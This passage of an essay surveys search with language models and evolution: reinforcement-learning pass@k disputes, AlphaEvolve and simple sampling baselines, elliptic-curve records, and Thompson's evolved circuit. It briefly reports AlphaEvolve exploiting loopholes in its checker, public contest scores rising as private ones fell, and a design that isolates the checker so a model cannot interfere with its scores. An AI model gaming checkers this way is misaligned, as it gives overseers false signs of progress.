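| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% |

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 125 groups on average before one contains a correct answer to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 100, sampling 256 answers will usually produce a correct one, but 92% of training groups won't contain any.

Larger groups of attempts help, but they take more computation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, used hints instead. A small language model suggested a technique, such as the Pythagorean theorem, without having to solve the problem. With hints and eight attempts per problem, the trained model's average first-attempt score on five sets of mathematics problems was 48.9%. Ordinary training reached 45.4% with eight attempts per problem, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64.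 Randomly chosen hints worked better than the ones ranked most useful, which suggests that the hints helped mainly by adding variety.

### Whether training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. This held across several algorithms, model families and types of problem. The paper concluded that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

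Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this reversal pass@k inversion and proposes that it happens because training on some problems changes parameters the model also uses for others. This can make a rare correct solution less likely before the model has ever been rewarded for it. Failed groups don't directly penalise the solution, since they have no effect at all.

Zhou tested a remedy on a model called Qwen2.5-7B. If the base model failed all eight of a set of trial attempts at a problem, training on that problem only discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Ordinary training went ahead on the rest. These are the average results on a set of difficult mathematics problems:

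| Attempts allowed | Base model | Ordinary training | Training with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The inversion is only 0.8 points, about the size of the typical variation between training runs, and on an easier set of problems ordinary training slightly raised the score at 256 attempts. Zhou found a much larger loss, 39 points, on problems the base model rarely solved. The size of that loss is uncertain because the paper reports about 654 lost problems in this category but about 201 overall, which cannot both be right if they describe the same set. The better evidence is that the remedy improved the results at every number of attempts, so any loss from ordinary training can be avoided.

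Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that some loss is unavoidable. Liu treats a model as a mixture of strategies whose probabilities add up to 100%, so making one more common makes others rarer. If each strategy can solve some problem that no other strategy can, any improvement in the average first-attempt score must make at least one problem harder to solve.

For example, suppose strategy A always solves nine problems out of ten, and strategy B always solves only the tenth. A base model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If training raises the use of A to 95%, pass@1 rises to 86%, but pass@8 falls to 93.4% because the model now has only a 34% chance of solving the tenth problem in eight attempts. The trained model can still solve that problem if given more attempts, and its pass@64 is 99.6%, the same as the base model's pass@8.

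Liu's theorem is correct for this model, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Liu shows that the loss can disappear if one strategy does nearly as well as the specialists on their own problems. The set of strategies is also assumed to be fixed, so training can only change how often the model uses each one. This assumption excludes the other side's claim that training can produce a strategy the base model did not have.

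Cai and colleagues claim to have extended the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model solved rarely or never. They chose 20 near the limit of its ability and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over five models and three problem sets, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved in total. The total number unsolved fell only to 350, so the models must also have lost 38 problems that they could solve before.

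The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range. The results for ordinary training, which uses no teacher, varied more than their average suggests. On one set of problems, it cut a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. On another, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. Training without a teacher can therefore widen or narrow the range that pass@256 measures, depending on the model.

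Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model can guess the right answer. Cai and colleagues used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. Some of the base models' late successes may be lucky guesses. Cai and colleagues cite other studies that also judge the reasoning behind an answer, and these are more favourable to reinforcement learning.

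The dispute partly depends on how rare a solution must be before it counts as missing. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right one time in ten, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to nine in ten, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. Had it trained only on the ten-step problem, it would have had practically nothing to learn from, because almost every group of attempts would have failed. Every update during the easier practice only made an existing step more frequent, but for practical purposes the model has gained a new ability. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, since no feasible number of random games would have included one of professional standard.

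## Language models as generators: what the search adds

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, a language model begins with what it has learned from its training text, which includes textbooks, research papers and a vast amount of code. If someone asks it for a program that packs circles into a square, its first attempt will usually run and will often use a sensible method. A blind generator would almost never produce such a program.

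This makes it harder to say what a successful search has achieved, because the model might have given the same answer if simply asked enough times. Several groups tested this in 2026 by comparing elaborate searches with much simpler ones.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch combined a language model with an evolutionary search over programs. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for large sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe its loop:

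1. The designer supplies a checker and a few simple programs that produce candidates.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and puts their code in a prompt, along with any advice from the designer.
3. The language model writes a changed version.
4. The checker runs the new program for a limited time and scores what it produces.
5. The system stores the program with its score and returns to step 2.

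This is cumulative selection with a different source of mutations. A language model's changes, unlike Avida's random copying errors, can replace one method with another in a single step, and they usually leave a program that still runs.

The checker can be very simple. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives the example of fitting the largest possible equal circles into a square with sides of length 1. A program proposes the centres, and the checker calculates the largest radius that fits. This is the smaller of the shortest distance from a centre to an edge and half the shortest distance between two centres. The checker contains no method for packing circles. Two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) can have a radius of 0.25. Moving the centres to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) raises the radius to 0.283, and the best possible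 is about 0.293.

The two systems differ mainly in scale:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of using a larger model | None | Better results |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, with more context and feedback |

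AlphaEvolve used far fewer samples, which suggests that a better generator needs less search, though the extra information in its prompts may also have helped.

### Searching over programs

Both systems search for a program that produces the solution rather than for the solution itself. Georgiev and colleagues explain why with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. Given 50 points, the task is to connect as many pairs as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. A traditional search starts with a random graph and adds or removes one connection at a time. The 1,225 possible connections allow about 10³⁶⁹ different graphs.

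The best graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly symmetrical, and a short program can generate it. Many different programs can do so, which gives a search more ways to find it. The graphs where a traditional search gets stuck are mostly messy, and there may be no simple program that generates them. Levin's search also benefits from short programs, but it searches for them blindly.

The drawback is that calling a language model takes vastly more computation than changing one connection in a graph. When scoring takes little computation, a traditional search can make up for generating less promising candidates by testing far more of them.

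In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", the language model writes programs that are search procedures. Each program receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. Early in a run, procedures that explore widely tend to do best, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final object may come from a chain of procedures, which can make it difficult to trace how the search found it.

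In "generalizer mode", the model must instead write one program that works for every size of a problem. The checker tests the program on a range of sizes. The hope is that the model will find a pattern in its solutions to the small cases.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

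One problem was to find the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found new constructions in three, four and five dimensions, but they improved only the less important terms in the formulas for the size. The four-dimensional construction matched one in a published paper except in a three-dimensional part of the grid. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model could have learned from it in training.

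In another experiment, a small hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set, a relative of the Kakeya set, is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. In a two-dimensional grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. It immediately started finding much smaller sets and eventually reached that number. The construction was already in the literature, so the hint may have helped the model recall it, or may only have prompted it to try a different approach.

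The choice of model mattered less on an easy problem than on a hard one. On the easy problem, which concerned the overlap of a function with itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost roughly 15 times as much per word of input and 30 times as much per word of output. Repeated calls to the cheap model beat the best published result for a few dollars. On the hard problem, which was to construct Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate ones. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model's weaker suggestions were more varied.

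AlphaEvolve failed to match the best known results on some of the problems. It did best when the score improved smoothly. For instance, in a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting how many touched. It was designed to find examples, so it could show that a set of a certain size exists but not that no smaller one does. In some runs it exploited loopholes in the checker.

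Subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### Sampling without evolution

The 67 problems show what the whole system can do, but not whether it needs the evolutionary part. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared three methods on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had $20 per problem to spend on Google's Gemini 2.5 models:

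- ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, ran for 500 to 800 generations.
- Plain sampling gave the model the same prompt over and over and kept the best program.
- Sequential sampling asked for a batch of programs, showed the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asked for another batch.

Neither sampling method favours high-scoring programs until it picks the winner at the end. Even so, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are the results for four problems in which a higher score is better:

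| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Smallest triangle formed by a set of points | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |

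Gideoni and colleagues had to use AlphaEvolve's published scores because the system is not open to the public. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more advice from experts than they did. Their models' training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve was announced, so the models could not have memorised its answers.

The comparison has limits. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, and all three methods reached the same score on two of the nine problems. The sphere problem also shows that a model starting from scratch can fall far short of the best known answer. Still, the results are strong evidence that repeated requests to a good model can produce much of what looks like evolutionary progress.

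Advice in the prompt was one of two things that made a larger difference than the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve's usual circle-packing prompt includes tips about the best arrangements, and all three runs with it reached the score its developers had reported. Only one of three runs did so after most of the tips were removed.

The other factor was how people formulated the problem. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of the systems had made that change, because it lay outside the code they could alter.

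### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program, prompt and score from 121 evolutionary runs of 100 rounds each. Their collection, EvoTrace, covers four open-source systems, five language models, six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems.

The most common changes adjusted numbers in the code and left the method alone. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary tuning could replace the later part of a run. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only the numbers, with 24 tests per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, 100 rounds of evolution had reached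 a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886.

The sample is small, and the earlier rounds had produced each tuned program. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the value of evolution at the start of a run, when the basic method takes shape. But it suggests that later rounds often use a language model for work that a program can do at much lower cost.

The model also repeated itself. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines it added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. In one run, it removed a setting of 0.99992, restored it within five rounds, then removed and restored it again. The 30% includes comments and blank lines, so it overstates how much real work the model repeated, but the share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. These systems store every program, but the model sees only the few they put in its prompt.

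To find out how much breakthroughs depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and gave each one to a model ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but typically reached 76% of its score. The best circle packings above differ by less than 0.01%, so a prompt could reliably produce a working program that still fell well short of a record.

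The changes most likely to help were not the most common ones. Adding or removing an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of improving the score, and replacing a core part of the algorithm had about 1.5 times. Most outside libraries contain methods that people developed and tested long ago, so a model that imports one brings in human knowledge directly. However, the library figure comes from only 104 changes, and the automatic labels agreed least well with a human's in this category.

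On the contest problems, a rising public score did not always mean a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests that decide the real contest. In nine, the private result fell while the public score rose. Most of these falls were small, but three were larger than 200 rating points, and one was nearly 2,000. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610.

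### Hill Sampling

If elaborate evolution adds little to plain sampling, a natural next step is to add its parts back one at a time. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, added back only the practice of keeping the best program so far. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 revisions of that program, and the best revision replaces it if it scores at least as well. This is the (1+1) algorithm with many copies per round and a language model in place of random bit flips.

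Beck and colleagues tested Hill Sampling on three problems, using a different freely available model for each. They allowed every method to request the same number of programs. Hill Sampling clearly beat plain sampling on circle packing. On a problem about overlapping functions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Hill Sampling found the best single result, although plain sampling did well on average. There was no significant difference on the problem about sums and differences of sets.

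It also beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on the first two problems by tiny margins. Its total radius for 26 circles was 2.63598308, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276, and it beat the previous published record by less than one part in 100 million. On the Erdős problem, a system that trains its model during the search still scored better.

Beck and colleagues tried many additions to Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem, including archives of earlier programs, separate populations and rules that favour unusual programs. None gave a significant advantage. They also tried updating the model during the search, which raised its average score on circle packing but lowered its best score. As in the dispute over pass@k, improving the average can make rare successes less likely.

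Keeping the best candidate helps little when a designer has started the search in the wrong place. On the sets problem, all the methods stalled at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program looked only at whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known solutions spread tens of thousands of numbers over a range of up to millions. In a separate run with a different model, Beck and colleagues removed the starting program and added a note about what good solutions look like, and the score rose to 99%.

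Hill Sampling and Gideoni's results are compatible, since both show that a simple method can rival an elaborate one. Hill Sampling also shows that it can be worth building on the best candidate. Neither shows that one simple method is best everywhere, and the No Free Lunch theorem gives little reason to expect that. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 30 search strategies with equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

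### The elliptic-curve records

A contest to find unusual elliptic curves shows how a language model can fit into a search that people had been refining for decades. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. Mathematicians study its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The curve in this example passes through (−2, 3) and (2, 5). The line through them meets the curve again at (1/4, 33/8), which is also rational, and drawing more lines through rational points produces infinitely many others.

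The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate infinite families of others in this way. The example has rank 2, but most curves have rank 0 or 1. Nobody knows if there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

Finding a curve of high rank is difficult, but a certificate makes the result easy to check. A certificate that a curve has rank at least 30 consists of its equation and 30 independent points. The checker confirms that each point lies on the curve, then calculates a determinant that is zero exactly when the points are not independent. The certificate proves only a minimum rank. According to MathWorld, the 31 independent points found for one record curve prove that its rank is at least 31, but the claim that it is exactly 31 depends on two conjectures.

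Record hunters use an informed generator because trying equations at random would be hopeless. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a surface whose slices are elliptic curves, almost all of which have at least 17 independent points. According to *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), 17 is the maximum for a surface of this type whose equation uses only rational numbers. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that one of the slices has at least 28 independent points, while the previous record was 24.

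Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun chose which slices to examine closely using a method they describe in *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion* (2020). It replaces the numbers in a curve's equation with their remainders after division by a small prime p, then counts the solutions, N. Curves of high rank tend to have more solutions than usual, so adding up log(N/p) for many primes gives a quick estimate of how promising a curve is. A slower program then looks for extra points on the most promising curves. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that this search found a slice with 12 points beyond the guaranteed 17, for a record of 29.

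The search therefore has two checkers. The quick score can be wrong, but it grades candidates and so guides the search, which the exact certificate can't do. A misleading score can waste time or cause the search to miss a good curve, but it can't produce a false record.

On August 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell published an elliptic curve of rank at least 30, which they had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Three days later they published one of rank at least 31. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* prints the prompt. It contains definitions of an elliptic curve and its rank, and a request for a curve with 30 independent points, given as five whole-number coefficients and 30 exact x-coordinates. It includes no instructions for finding one, so it comes close to Minsky's puzzle principle.

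The model may have had help beyond the prompt, however. Spektrum points out that nobody outside the team knows what preparation went into the result, including whether the team gave the model other instructions or trained it on the problem. In *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff adds that Alpöge and Howell both know a great deal about elliptic curves.

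Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. They apparently did not come from the kind of useful new idea that Epoch AI hopes for in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a page that sets the same problem as a test for AI. Lewis Combes, a mathematician who took part in the search, had half expected a stream of further records from some unpublished method, but none appeared.

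The next record again came from people. By October 17, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, had found a curve of rank at least 32. Its equation has coefficients of up to 106 digits, and the certificate in *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points. Quanta Magazine describes Li as one of the main figures in the AI search, so the record was not a victory over AI. Li also found several other surfaces as useful as the one Elkies had discovered.

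Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found only three of rank at least 32, or about one in three billion billion, even using surfaces that make high ranks much more likely. One computer checking a billion curves a second would need more than 300 years to search that many. The language model helped people set up and run the search, but the search still had to be enormous.

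### One prompt per problem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* says that solving several hundred open problems had seemed inconceivable a few months earlier.

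AlphaEvolve sends its model thousands of prompts per problem and scores every reply. Here there was usually one prompt and one finished argument, so this may not count as generate-and-test search.

A reasoning model can make several attempts at a problem in response to one prompt. Before it replies, it can write out an approach, find a mistake, and start again. The model then acts as both generator and checker, like the animals Dennett imagined, which test actions in an inner environment. If the model, like other reasoning models, practised on problems with checkable answers, its training also involved trial and error. Campbell would have called this an example of guided trials that rest on earlier, blinder ones.

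Newell and Simon's definition of search covers the manuscripts, but it also covers ordinary calculation, so it doesn't distinguish search from any other way of solving a problem. A more useful question is whether something separate from the generator decides which candidates to keep.

Some of the October work fits that standard well. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. It doesn't matter how the model arrived at the arguments in those papers, but for the rest, readers have to rely on the model, the company and other mathematicians. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

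There was also a kind of search across problems. About 9% of the 4,000 problems led to a published solution or some progress. Someone who wants an answer to one particular question can't move on to another, as a company can when it wants to solve as many as possible.

AgentDiscover lies between these two arrangements. Farahbakhsh and colleagues let a language model plan the whole search, including which earlier candidates to study, what experiments to run and when to change strategy. The model thus takes over most of the search procedure that designers used to write. Only the checker and the record of past attempts stay on a separate server, so that the model can't interfere with its own scores. On 11 standard tasks, AgentDiscover did at least as well as every rival system that used the same model.

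### How far these systems exceed their designers

In all the new results, the answer was unknown to everyone beforehand, not only to the person who set up the search.

Whether the method was missing depends on whose knowledge is considered. Bérczi is a geometer who used AlphaEvolve on problems in combinatorics, partly outside his own field. Such a user may have no method, even when a specialist could have found the same construction with enough time. The elliptic-curve records are a weaker example of a missing method, since mathematicians had known for 20 years how to search for such curves. The October manuscripts are the strongest example, because they include solutions to problems that nobody had known how to solve.

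Explanations are missing less often. A proof gives reasons, even if people take months to understand them, and some of AlphaEvolve's constructions were clear enough for Tao to build on in his own papers. But the 32 points on the record curve prove only that its rank is at least 32, not why it has so many independent points when almost all the other curves in the search had fewer.

These successes depend heavily on knowledge already in the model. Plain sampling would not rival evolution if the model did not already produce good programs, and a search that imports a standard optimisation library uses other people's solutions. The results are still new, but the designer's ignorance is a poor guide to how much understanding went into the search. The model's training text serves the same purpose as the directory that Ashby's secretary used, except that it did not list the answers to these problems.

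## Solutions that work but are not understood

The record elliptic curve will always have rank at least 32, whether or not anyone can explain it. An unexplained machine is more worrying because it has to keep working when conditions change. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved in the 1990s.

### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to evolve a circuit that could tell apart two square-wave tones, one repeating every 1 millisecond and the other every 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made the task easy, but Thompson did not provide one, or any other component outside the chip. Each part of the chip responds in a few nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times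 faster than the quicker tone repeats, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The chip was a grid of small cells. Bits in its memory determined what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner. Specifying them took 1,800 bits, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To score each string, a computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings in that generation were offspring of the current ones, and better strings were more likely to be parents. Each offspring had an average of 2.7 mutations.

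The score had to reward very small improvements. Earlier experiments had recorded only whether the output was above or below the level that counts as a digital 1, and they failed. Thompson also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Without the adjustment, such circuits scored slightly above zero, and the search could not find anything better.

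No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 trials and two to three weeks.

Thompson then wrote a program to find out which cells mattered. It held randomly chosen cells at constant values, and left them that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

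Engineers normally prevent such effects. They divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and often use a clock to synchronize them, because otherwise they could not work out what the circuit would do. Thompson imposed none of these rules. The score depended only on the output voltage, so the search could use any property of the silicon that raised the score.

As a result, the circuit depended on its surroundings. The chip's temperature had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

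The circuit also depended partly on its particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower, but another was within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

### What analysis could explain

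Thompson and a colleague later tried to work out how the circuit measured time. They found that it responded to the length of each high pulse in the wave, although nothing in the circuit seemed to change during the pulse. Its signals settled within about 20 nanoseconds and its power consumption fell to the resting level. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output was correct for its length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved this way. The researchers' best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

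The rest of the circuit was easier to explain. After each pulse, part of it oscillated briefly in one of two ways, depending on the pulse's length, and other parts turned this into a steady output. The timing of the signals between these parts was crucial. The unconnected cells were on or next to the path of those signals and apparently fine-tuned the delays.

This partial explanation was enough to conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to work normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, because every high pulse reset the whole array to the same stable state. Some circuits do fail this way, and half-second tests would not reveal it.

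Knowing that a solution works, why it works and when it will stop working are therefore separate achievements. Thompson established by testing that his circuit worked. He never fully understood why, but he learned a good deal about when it would stop working, partly from the light bulb and the open windows and partly from the incomplete analysis. He still could not predict what the circuit would do in conditions he had neither tested nor analysed.

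### An antenna and a Go move

An evolved solution can also have well-understood physics but no design rationale. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center used evolutionary search to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. The antenna was a short wire bent at odd angles. The checker was a standard simulation of how wires radiate, so engineers could calculate the antenna's signal in any direction from its shape. But they could not give a reason for each bend, the way they could explain the design of a conventional antenna.

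When NASA changed the planned orbit, the first design no longer met the requirements. The engineers put the new requirements into the checker and ran the search again, without trying to work out which bends to alter. They had a new antenna in about a month.

AlphaGo made a famous unexplained move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. It played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where few professionals would have considered it. One commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network put the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000, but the program searched further ahead and rated it a good move.

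Professionals later explained much of what move 37 achieved, including how it supported stones elsewhere and built strength towards the centre, and some began to play similar moves. They were explaining the position, not how the program evaluated it. Two games later, AlphaGo misjudged the position after Lee's surprising 78th move, made several poor moves and lost. Understanding why move 37 was good did not help anyone predict that failure.

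### Whether to accept an unexplained solution

Dennett called the ability to do something without understanding it "competence without comprehension". He liked to quote a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that the theory of evolution implies one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this summary was accurate and that the critic was wrong only in finding it absurd. Natural selection produced eyes without any knowledge of optics. In Dennett's view, comprehension itself is built from many smaller abilities that involve little or no comprehension, so competence can't always depend on it.

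People have long relied on solutions they could not explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Gowers (2026) describes a more recent example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. His group at Cambridge had tried to understand how people prove interesting theorems so that computers could do it too. Language models can now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the work.

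The argument for accepting an unexplained solution is strongest when the solution comes with a certificate. Suppose X and Y are random numbers, possibly dependent, and X, Y and X + Y each carry at most one bit of information on average. Then X − Y can't carry more than two bits, because X and Y together carry no more than that. A classical argument lowers the limit to 11/6, or about 1.833, and the best examples reach about 1.779.

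Farnamfar (2026), in *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent*, lowered the limit to about 1.826 with a proof that a computer system discovered. The exact value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have 18 digits. Nothing in that fraction suggests why the limit should be there, and the true limit may well be lower. But independent programs checked the proof in exact arithmetic, so mathematicians can rely on the limit without understanding it.

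A theorem also comes with an exact statement of when it applies. Farnamfar's bound covers all pairs of random whole numbers, so anyone who knows it is correct can rely on it even for pairs nobody has tried. Thompson's circuit has no such statement. Tests show that it works in the conditions tested, but without an explanation there is little reason to trust it in others. The main argument against unexplained solutions therefore applies much more to machines than to proofs. Dennett himself worried that people would overestimate how much their machines comprehend and trust them with too much.

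More varied testing can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer. A circuit that passed would probably tolerate the whole range of conditions, even if no one understood it. But Thompson admitted that this might not work, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

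An unexplained solution also gives its designer little to reuse on other problems. An engineer who understands a circuit can redesign it for other tones, but Thompson would have had to evolve a new one. This is a minor drawback when another search takes only a few weeks, as it did for the NASA antenna, but a much bigger one when no search can solve the next problem.

### How people explained AlphaEvolve's constructions

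Studying an unexplained solution often makes it easier to understand. Georgiev and colleagues found it hard to interpret the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote to search for mathematical objects, but they could still study the objects the programs found. Two of their experiments led to new papers by Terence Tao.

The question about X − Y belongs to a family called the arithmetic Kakeya problem. AlphaEvolve improved the best known example only in the eighth decimal place. The researchers then had it write code to handle hundreds of related problems at once, with other combinations of X and Y in place of X − Y. Many of the solutions looked like bell curves on a grid, which suggested a general rule for X + sY, where s is a fraction. Under this rule, the limit approaches two bits as the numerator or denominator of s grows, with a gap roughly proportional to 1 divided by the logarithm of their size.

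Tao (2025) proved more general results of this kind in *Sum-difference exponents for boundedly many slopes, and rational complexity*. For one half of the rule for X + sY, AlphaEvolve's examples directly inspired the proof that the limit is at least as high as the rule states. The researchers guessed the other half and proved it with existing methods. The rule also covers fractions that AlphaEvolve never tried.

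The second paper came from AlphaEvolve's work on three-dimensional Nikodym sets. For every point in a grid, a Nikodym set contains a whole line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The goal was to leave out as many points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote a program for grids of any size, which made its construction easier to read than the results of its search programs. In a grid of q³ points, the construction left out eight curved surfaces of about q² points each.

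*New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how this led to a theorem. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, extended the construction and produced an argument, marked in its output as not rigorous, that a set could leave out about 2q² log q points. People who examined the argument saw that leaving out points at random would achieve the same number, with a simple proof.

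The surfaces were still useful. The set needs lines that miss every surface left out, so the best surfaces are those a line is most likely to miss. Deep Think had used a chance of about 37%, which is right for surfaces defined by very complicated equations. About half of all quadratic equations have no solution, so for quadratic surfaces the chance is 50%, the highest possible. A set should therefore be able to leave out about 44% more surfaces if they are quadratic.

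The missing points need lines too, which is difficult. A quadratic with a solution usually has two, so nearly every line through a missing point hits a second missing point on the same surface. Deep Think identified this problem but did not solve it. Tao got around it by putting some points back at random and repairing the few remaining failures, which gave up part of the gain.

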